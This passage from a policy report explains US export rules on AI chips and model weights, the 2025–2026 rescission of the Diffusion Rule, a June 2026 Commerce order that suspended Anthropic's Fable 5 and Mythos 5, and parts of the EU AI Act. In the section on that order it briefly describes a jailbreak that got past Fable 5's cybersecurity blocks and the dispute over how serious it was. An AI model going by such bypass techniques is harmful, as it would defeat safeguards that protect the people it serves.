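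Exports to China fell under a different exception, Notified Advanced Computing, which required the exporter to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping. Officials would then check whether the buyer had military or intelligence ties, whether the chip exceeded a TPP of 2,800 or a memory bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes a second, and whether the buyer planned to join many chips into a cluster. The RTX 4090 exceeds both technical limits, so a notice for it could have attracted attention. Nvidia avoided this process by selling a slightly slower card in China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP just under 4,800. Owners of either card could generally resell it within China without a licence or notice.

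The table below applies these rules to a fast gaming card and a small firm's server. In each case, the buyer is a civilian living in their home country.

| Buyer's country | RTX 4090 gaming card | Server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (ally) | No licence or notice | No licence, but the buyer signs a certificate |
| Poland (middle tier) | No licence or notice | No licence if ordered directly from abroad, with a certificate; a local dealer needs a licence, with approval presumed |
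| China | No licence, but the exporter notifies BIS and waits | Licence needed, with denial presumed |

In every row, the paperwork concerned the sale. None of these buyers needed permission to load a model afterwards, and the exporter didn't have to find out which models they planned to run.

### What a Chinese firm could still use

The China controls limited inference in practice, because a Shanghai firm that wanted eight H100s to run an open model couldn't normally buy them. BIS adopted these controls in October 2022 because it believed Chinese military and intelligence services could benefit from even a small number of advanced chips. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which it called critical to both training and inference at scale.

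Even so, TPP is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a language model. It measures arithmetic, whereas the speed at which a chip writes an answer for one user depends mainly on how fast it can read the weights from memory. For each new token, the chip must read all the weights that the model uses. The upper limit is therefore:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights used**

Nvidia had designed a chip for China, the H20, that took advantage of this. Its TPP was 2,368, which was 15% of the H100's and low enough to fall outside the chip entry. But it could read 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. For a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 35 gigabytes, memory speed limits output to about 114 tokens a second on an H20 and 96 on an H100. The H100 is much better at processing long prompts or serving many users at once, since both take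 more arithmetic. For a small firm with a few users, the H20, which Nvidia could sell freely in January 2025, was arguably as good as the restricted H100.

The Shanghai firm could also rent computing power in another country, because BIS controlled the movement of chips, and a customer who sends questions to a computer abroad doesn't receive the chip.

### Conditions for approved data centres

Companies that wanted more chips than the allowance or the country allocation permitted could apply to become a "validated end user". A company based in the United States or an allied country could get a single approval for data centres in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. Companies from the middle tier could seek approval country by country, for up to about 40,000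 H100s in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, these chips did not count towards the country's allocation.

BIS set the middle-tier limits about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced training runs to need, which again shows that it had training in mind.

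In return, approved companies had to follow the guidelines that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. Paragraph 7 is the closest the rule came to addressing inference directly. Unless BIS agreed, it barred an approved company from training a model covered by ECCN 4E091 outside the United States and its listed allies, or from renting out computing power for such training to a company based outside those countries. It allowed fine-tuning of a controlled model with up to 25% of the operations used in its original training.

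The paragraph provides that offering access to models over the internet, or renting out computing power for inference, is "not prohibited" unless the government places equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. A firm in Mumbai could therefore rent chips in an approved Indian data centre and run Llama 3.1 405B on them.

The condition about American computing resources serves partly to assure foreign customers that any limits they faced on inference would also apply to customers of American data centres. It also suggests that BIS had considered that it might restrict inference one day and wanted to be able to do so everywhere at once. The supplement specifies no capability level or other trigger for such restrictions.

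Other paragraphs did cover what an approved data centre ran. Paragraph 9 made the company responsible for ensuring that nobody used its controlled items to support Chinese military or intelligence bodies, or human rights abuses such as censorship and unlawful surveillance. If a police force had rented chips there to sort through dissidents' messages with an open model, the data centre could have lost its approved status. Paragraph 15 required the company to keep usage logs, and middle-tier operators also had to give BIS a list of their current customers twice a year. People who rented machines in these centres would have had much less privacy than people who used their own.

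The supplement ends with the exemption for intentional publication mentioned in the previous section, so an approved data centre could host an open model for download without meeting the storage conditions for controlled weights. The exemption probably didn't help a developer who wanted to train a very large model in India and publish it later, because paragraph 7 restricts the training itself, which happens before the weights are published.

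CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the federal regulations, still included paragraph 7 and the publication exemption on 26 August 2026, more than a year after BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

### The warning to cloud companies

BIS also gave guidance to cloud companies that weren't in the approved programme. Its "Know Your Customer" guidance lists red flags, which are signs that a seller should ask more questions before going ahead. The Diffusion Rule added red flag 28, which covers companies that provide computing services to help train a controlled model for a customer based outside the United States and its listed allies.

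BIS was concerned that the customer would take the finished weights abroad without a licence, which could make the cloud company an accomplice. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

Red flag 28 concerns training and doesn't mention inference. A cloud company in Virginia that rented 20,000 chips to an Indian laboratory for a training run of 10^26 operations should have asked about the weights. If the same laboratory rented eight chips to run a model downloaded from Hugging Face, the warning didn't apply because there were no new weights to export.

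### Controlling a sale and controlling what the owner runs

An export licence mainly lets the government decide who gets a chip. It can also come with promises about later use, since a controlled chip stays under the EAR after it leaves the United States. Buyers who used the yearly allowance had to certify that they wouldn't use the chips for anything forbidden by Part 744 of the EAR, which covers purposes such as nuclear weapons and missiles. A firm in Nairobi that ran an open model on its eight H100s to help design a missile would have broken that promise, but it could have used the same model to write tenders. By the test in the first section, running the model was unregulated in both cases.

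The limits on sales could still have made inference scarcer. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that data centres run models as well as train them, and that the quotas limited computing power in most countries. The effect would have been greatest for large services. On the same assumptions as before, a country's basic allocation of 50,000 H100s could serve a 70-billion-parameter model to about 700,000 people at once. That isn't many for India, although older chips, small orders and approved data centres would have added to the total. Such shortages raise the price of rented inference for users of both open and closed models.

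BIS could have gone further under its existing powers. It argued that a worldwide licence requirement would let it set conditions for buyers, and it might have required licensed data centres to report heavy users or refuse to run certain models. Such conditions would have applied only to chips that needed a licence or other authorisation. An American who bought an H100 from an American dealer wasn't exporting it, and someone running Inkling 2 Mini on a Mac wouldn't have needed a controlled chip.

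## The rule's rescission in May 2025 and the guidance issued with it

BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until 19 November 2026. During those eighteen months, companies with closed weights were formally subject to a licence requirement that nobody enforced. The requirement never applied to people running published weights, but they could be affected by a warning about using certain Chinese AI chips, which BIS issued on the day of the announcement.

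### The announcement of 13 May 2025

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. In a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that giving dozens of countries second-tier status would have hurt relations with them. BIS promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and, at some later date, a replacement.

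The press release doesn't mention model weights. BIS neither repeated nor withdrew its January argument that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks.

To remove a regulation from the code, an agency has to publish a new rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, not just issue a press release. BIS was inconsistent about what it had done. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that BIS "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release but "initiated" one in the PDF. The Commerce Department later told GAO that it had only begun the process.

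Exporters found this hard to work with. In June 2025, Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a government advisory committee that she would advise complying with the rules as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

### Eighteen months as unenforced law

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, so the Act did not yet cover it. But GAO found that the order not to enforce was a rule under the Act, because it applied to everyone and suspended their licensing duties. BIS had not sent the order to Congress.

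The decision made the legal position more awkward, although it didn't restart enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking whether their chips and model weights were controlled. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so in theory officials could pursue a company until June 2030 for an unlicensed transfer of closed weights made in June 2025. The company would have an obvious defence, since BIS had told the whole industry that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

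BIS had already tried once to complete this work, with a rule that it sent to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). The requirement dated from 2023, and some in the industry had been unsure whether it still applied.

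### Removal from the code

BIS published the formal rescission in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. It included the rescission in a rule mainly about remote access to chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and noted there that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the category for closed model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), an investment newsletter, lists other provisions BIS removed: the rule on foreign-made weights, red flag 28 for cloud companies, the legal definition of "model weights" and the yearly chip allowance. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips.

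As of December 2026, American export regulations no longer have a control specific to model weights. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 2027 and could still revise it.

### What replaced it

The new controls concern chips and data centres. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provided this much have until February 2027 to get a licence.

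This partly closes the gap described in the previous section, which let a Shanghai firm that couldn't buy H100s rent them abroad. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power remotely wasn't an export. The November rule narrows that position.

It also addresses inference more directly than the Diffusion Rule did. BIS wrote that it wanted to keep these companies from getting enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. Still, the threshold is high for a firm that only wants to run a model. Eight rented H100s provide about 1% of the threshold amount. Reaching it would take about 760, enough to serve the 70-billion-parameter model to about 11,000 people at once on the assumptions used earlier. The small firm might be affected indirectly,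 because a data centre may have to add up the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers, including across linked sites. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is part of an American company and the supplier files reports. Under the Diffusion Rule, small firms in Warsaw and São Paulo could both have ordered eight H100s directly from abroad without a licence. Now the firm in Warsaw wouldn't even need the certificate, but the firm in São Paulo would ordinarily need a licence.

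### The warning about Huawei chips

General Prohibition 10, a long-standing part of the EAR, forbids people from buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting or using an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it, or is about to. It works somewhat like a ban on handling stolen goods.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on the same day as the rescission announcement, applies this prohibition to advanced Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D AI data-centre chips. BIS reasoned that such chips are probably subject to the EAR even when a Chinese factory makes them, because the designer used American software or the factory used equipment based on American technology. The designer would therefore probably have needed a licence to send its design files to the factory,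 and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. If they had no licences, the chips are the product of a violation, and anyone who knowingly uses one risks fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges.

The prohibition is on "use", and BIS did not distinguish between training and inference. Answering questions with a downloaded model on an Ascend chip is therefore covered, as is training a new model on one.

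Suppose a company in Frankfurt runs an open model on its own server of Huawei Ascend 910C chips. This is regulated local inference by the test in the first section, because the company risks a violation whatever it uses the model for. But the restriction comes entirely from the chip. The company would still risk a violation if it used the server to forecast the weather instead, but not if it moved the same weights to an Nvidia server.

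Most people who run models locally will never encounter this restriction. It applies to chips that meet the technical criteria of the data-centre entry, ECCN 3A090, and come from companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. It does not cover Macs, Nvidia gaming cards, or Chinese chips too slow to meet the criteria.

The user must also have known, or had reason to know, about the violation, according to the law firm Freshfields. By publishing a presumption about the three Ascend chips, BIS made it difficult for a company that owns one to claim it didn't know. The company can protect itself by confirming with its supplier that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the transfer of the chips back. BIS also promised not to pursue anyone who gets a chip solely to test its technical capabilities.

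The guidance also applies to people outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. BIS would struggle to enforce it in Shenzhen, but the threat is more serious for a company in Frankfurt or Kuala Lumpur that buys American technology and could lose access to it. BIS didn't specify how the prohibition applies to someone who rents an Ascend chip online, though renting one to run a model looks much like using it.

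This warning concerned an existing prohibition and didn't depend on the Diffusion Rule's control on weights. Its main legal basis, the rule on foreign-made advanced chips, is one of the provisions BIS kept in November 2026.

### The policy statement on training

BIS issued a second document that day about American chips used to train models for companies headquartered in embargoed countries. The press release describes it as covering "training and inference", but the policy statement (BIS, 2025) doesn't mention inference. It is only about training, which it defines as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using algorithms to improve its performance.

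Under the statement, a licence may be necessary when someone knows that a model being trained will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This can apply to a company that ships chips to a cloud provider, a provider that switches its existing chips to training such a model, and an American who helps with the training. An engineer from Texas who helped a Beijing company train a model, knowing that Chinese military intelligence would use it, could need a licence even if no chip crossed a border. BIS can also restrict a foreign company's access to American goods by adding it to the Entity List for this kind of training, even if the company has broken no rule.

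The definition has no compute threshold, so a substantial fine-tuning run on an open model would probably count. The policy statement wouldn't apply if the engineer only installed a downloaded model on the Beijing company's server. The older controls it interprets might still apply, because they concern weapons and military intelligence, and a model can help with either without further training.

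A third document lists warning signs that a buyer may be diverting chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that in this document BIS asks companies to look into cloud providers that use advanced chips, especially providers outside a group of mostly allied countries.

### American chips for Chinese users

US export policy has changed several times for Chinese firms that want to run models on Nvidia chips. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences for some chips that had not needed them, including the H20, which was well suited to inference. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for some advanced chips in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if the exporter meets security, testing and production criteria, according to Miller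 & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

The best-known chip in that class is Nvidia's H200. It has the same TPP as the H100 but reads 4,800 gigabytes a second from memory. Its upper limit for the compressed 70-billion-parameter model is therefore about 137 tokens a second for one user, compared with 96 on the H100. A Shanghai firm licensed to buy H200s would have a better machine for running open models than the H100 it couldn't buy in 2025.

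### What the rescission changed for each kind of user

The table compares two cases: an American company that wants to send a closed model covered by 4E091 to a customer in India, and a person who runs published weights at home on an ordinary computer.

| Period | Sending the closed weights to India | Running published weights at home |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | Rule in effect, but compliance not yet due | No licence |
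| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Licence required on paper, but not enforced | No licence |
| Since 19 November 2026 | No licence under 4E091 | No licence |

The company can now let a bank in Mumbai run the model on the bank's own servers. Under the Diffusion Rule, this would have required a licence that BIS would have presumptively refused. The company also no longer has to meet the licence exception's security conditions for storing weights abroad, although many developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights anyway. The EAR's general restrictions on embargoed countries, listed organisations and weapons still apply to unpublished weights.

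The rescission changed nothing for people running downloaded models at home, because the rule had exempted published weights. Even without that exemption, Kimi K3 would probably have stayed below the rule's training-compute threshold. To reach it, Moonshot would have had to train the model on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

The rescission may affect open models more in the future than it does now. While 4E091 was in the regulations, BIS could have controlled the largest published models by amending the exemption. Now it would first have to create a new category for model weights.

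## The US actions of 2026: an order against hosted models and a review that leaves out open weights

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are closed models that customers reach over the internet, and Anthropic turned them off for everyone within hours. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

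In August the administration finished a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. It reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Neither action applied to people running downloaded models on their own machines.

### The order and the shutdown

Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released to the public after blocking it from cybersecurity tasks. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive then told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, or a way past the blocks.

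On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times carried its story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Lutnick also included deemed exports, so the licence requirement covered foreigners inside the United States. A German engineer at Anthropic on a temporary visa could no longer use the company's own models. The Diffusion Rule had waived its licence requirement for permanent employees of American companies, but Lutnick's letter did not.

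The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

By the test in the first section, the government was regulating hosted use of Fable 5. The licence requirement didn't depend on what the user wanted to do, so a Canadian planning a holiday with the model lost access just as a hacker did.

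The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Lutnick gave no technical details in the letter, so outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right.

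### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS usually creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule, which applies to every exporter. It can also privately send one company what exporters call an "is informed" letter, informing it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment period.

BIS has often used such letters to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and has sometimes followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But a letter that covered every foreigner in the world was new.

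Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

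The first provision is a poor fit for a worldwide order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the provision concerns specified countries, and that Lutnick didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. The government could answer that a restriction by country would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Toronto. That worry is reasonable for an online service, but it hardly explains a ban on Anthropic's own engineers.

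The second provision requires Commerce to consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed this procedure. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same capability.

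### The withdrawal

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, in a second letter, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The approved organisations included American companies that operate critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

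On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on how to release current and future models. Commerce can impose the requirement again if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change.

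The government also influenced an OpenAI release that month without a publicly known licence requirement. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Such a request can work only while the company still controls access to the model.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

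Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The request goes to a data centre, the model runs there, and a page of text comes back. Lutnick's letter applies only if the EAR control the model and answering the request counts as exporting the model.

The EAR cover "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick didn't say which other items Fable 5 was required for. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before models like Fable 5 existed.

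The second requirement is harder for the government to meet. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a foreigner who glances at an item hasn't necessarily received the technology in it, and that potential access alone isn't enough either. The Toronto lawyer sees even less, because the weights, architecture and code all stay on the server.

BIS had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and the software industry had relied on them for years. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt.

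Harvard Law Review expects the government to rely on distillation in its argument. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, access to the model may be nearly as good as having its weights.

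But the EAR's deemed export rules exempt compiled programs, which carry a similar risk. With a lot of effort, an engineer can work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source code. Distillation also takes a massive number of queries. The risk of distillation might justify limits on customers who send millions of prompts, but it's a weak reason to treat one question about a contract as an export.

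Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that the controlled item is the model's answer. If Fable 5 writes instructions for a cyberattack, the text might be technology under the EAR, and the person who asked would receive it. This theory fits the government's stated worry much better, but it would cover only dangerous answers, not the lawyer's contract summary. To block every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models and didn't mention particular outputs.

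Anthropic had a possible defence of its own in section 734.7, which excludes published technology and software. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible because so many people were using the models. It looks weak, though, because the definition of "published" requires that people be free to copy the software or pass it on, and nobody outside Anthropic could do that with Fable 5.

Commerce might instead have relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Treasury Department administers sanctions under that Act, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and according to Harvard Law Review it would be an even weaker legal basis than the one Lutnick chose.

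### Why weights are a clearer case

If Anthropic sent the lawyer the weights and code instead, the lawyer would have the working model. Rozenshtein therefore thinks export controls apply most clearly to weights, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

A control on weights alone would have done little about the jailbreak. Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so the control would not have affected ordinary customers. It would have applied mainly to foreign employees who work with the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that some of them might have been best able to fix the problem.

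This also limits how much ECCN 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's category for closed weights, could have helped the government. According to Harvard Law Review, the rescission closed that route. The category was still formally in the regulations, but the government had promised not to enforce it, and suddenly doing so against one company would have been very awkward.

Commerce had no usable category for AI models, so an "is informed" letter was its quickest option. Even if 4E091 had been enforced, Anthropic could have kept letting foreigners use its models, because 4E091 covered only transfers of weights. To stop foreign customers from using Fable 5, Commerce had to treat access itself as the export, which is the part of its case with the least support in earlier practice.

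Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could write a more orderly control by publicly describing the dangerous capabilities and listing models that have them under 0Y521, a holding category in the EAR. Other developers would then know in advance whether they needed a licence. BIS would still have to show that remote access is an export for the control to cover customers.

### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 to build and run its software for lawyers. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, to have the order cancelled. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational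 materials.

A week later the order was no longer in effect. Legion dropped the case once its access returned, as its own lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The dispute over access therefore remains unresolved. If Commerce sends another company a similar letter, that company can make the same arguments but will have no ruling to rely on, and its customers may also lose the service before a judge can hear the case.

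### Why the same letter wouldn't work on published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 1 June, companies around the world would have had copies by 12 June. Anthropic could have closed its own service that evening, but a firm in Toronto with the weights on its own server could have kept using the model.

The letter would also have had a legal problem, because Section 744.22(b) applies to items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. BIS would first have had to change the exemption, and even then it could only have restricted further transfers.

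If a letter arrived shortly before publication, the weights would still be private and therefore within the EAR, so BIS could require a licence to send them to a foreign company. It is uncertain whether BIS could also forbid the developer to post them publicly. The developer would probably argue that this was a prior restraint on speech, as Daniel Bernstein did over encryption code in the 1990s.

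The day after Lutnick's letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the model. Z.ai promoted it as a model that any business could run on its own hardware in any country, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen.

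Graylin and Rosenwasser consider these releases deliberate responses to the American order. Z.ai may well have chosen its marketing with the order in mind, but it can't have trained the model that quickly. The options open to customers who lost access are more useful evidence. GLM-5.2 performed worse than the best closed models in AISI's tests, so a firm that switched to it from Fable 5 would probably have accepted a weaker model, but one that neither Z.ai nor the Commerce Department could turn off.

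That protection depends on having a copy. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models account for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to companies hosting the models. Those customers are using open models on other companies' computers, so a host can cut them off much as Anthropic did. But because the weights are public, they can move to another host or download the model themselves, whereas Fable 5's customers could only wait or choose a different model.

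### The August review framework

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary system and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Officials had until 1 August to design a process for examining models' cyber capabilities before release. They described the process to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies at a private meeting on 4 August and decided not to publish it.

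The known details of the review come from people briefed on it. A developer may give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies will examine it. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but that a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Open-weight models appear to be exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering those made by American companies. The exemption hardly matters for Chinese developers, since they are unlikely to volunteer their models for an American security review.

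The White House hasn't explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* gives two likely reasons. One is that anybody can remove an open model's safeguards, so checking them beforehand would achieve little. The other is that the administration wants American companies to release more open models to compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said the administration was very interested in ways to build them.

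The first reason is weaker than it looks. A review can test what a model is able to do as well as how reliably it refuses, and removing the safeguards doesn't make tests of ability less informative. Their results would arguably be more valuable for an open model, because officials would need to find a dangerous ability before publication. With a hosted model, the developer can still restrict access after release, as Anthropic did in June.

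The competitive reason is more convincing, and the industry had been pressing it. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared a letter from companies defending open models on 24 July. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Huang then met Trump, Lutnick and the treasury secretary the week before the framework meeting. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open models and sells the chips that run them. The timing is consistent with this lobbying having mattered, but doesn't prove that it did.

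The exemption may not last. Mitchell reports that officials at the 4 August meeting said they were considering whether to include open models. An extension would let the government raise concerns before the weights became public, though a developer could still decline to take part or publish despite the concerns. People who had already downloaded a model would have no new duties. Because the framework is secret, officials could extend it without the public finding out immediately.

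### The September accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new term for AI. Under the two-page document, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

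Neither Mascellino nor Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports any provision on open weights, so the accord doesn't appear to have changed the August exemption. It also doesn't seem to exempt open models from its commitments. If Nvidia or Google trained a frontier model and planned to publish the weights, the commitments on testing and auditing would presumably apply.

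Some of those promises would be much harder to keep after a model's weights are published. The signatories agreed to monitor their models during deployment and to ensure that the models don't break into other computer systems. Anthropic can watch for break-ins on its own servers and cut off a customer's access, but Nvidia has no comparable way to monitor a model that someone has downloaded. Developers of open-weight models would therefore have to do nearly all of this work before release.

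## What the EU AI Act requires of those who publish a model

The EU AI Act requires some of the work that companies only promise to do under the White House accord. A company that publishes a general-purpose AI model in the European Union must adopt a copyright policy and release a summary of its training data, even if it gives the model away. If the model is open source, the company can skip most of the other paperwork. This exemption does not cover the most powerful models, whose developers must also assess and reduce the dangers. None of these duties apply to a person who only downloads and runs the model.

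The EU is more lenient towards open models only if they are less powerful, whereas BIS exempted published weights from the Diffusion Rule no matter how powerful the model was.

### Why the duties fall on the developer

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the component that generates its output. One model can be used in thousands of systems. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), firms that build systems need a good understanding of the model to integrate it and to meet their own obligations. A bank that puts someone else's model into a customer-service chatbot can test the chatbot's answers, but it can't work out how the developer trained the model.

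The Act therefore puts the model-level duties on the "provider". This is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for payment or free. The first upload to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's platform, the Commission considers the developer to be the provider. For Inkling 2 Mini, the laptop model from the first section, that is Thinking Machines Lab and not Hugging Face. (A company that modifies a model heavily can become a provider too, as the next section explains.)

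The definition covers only models that someone supplies "in the course of a commercial activity". A hobbyist who publishes a model for fun may therefore have no duties, but a company can't avoid them just by giving its model away.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The four basic duties

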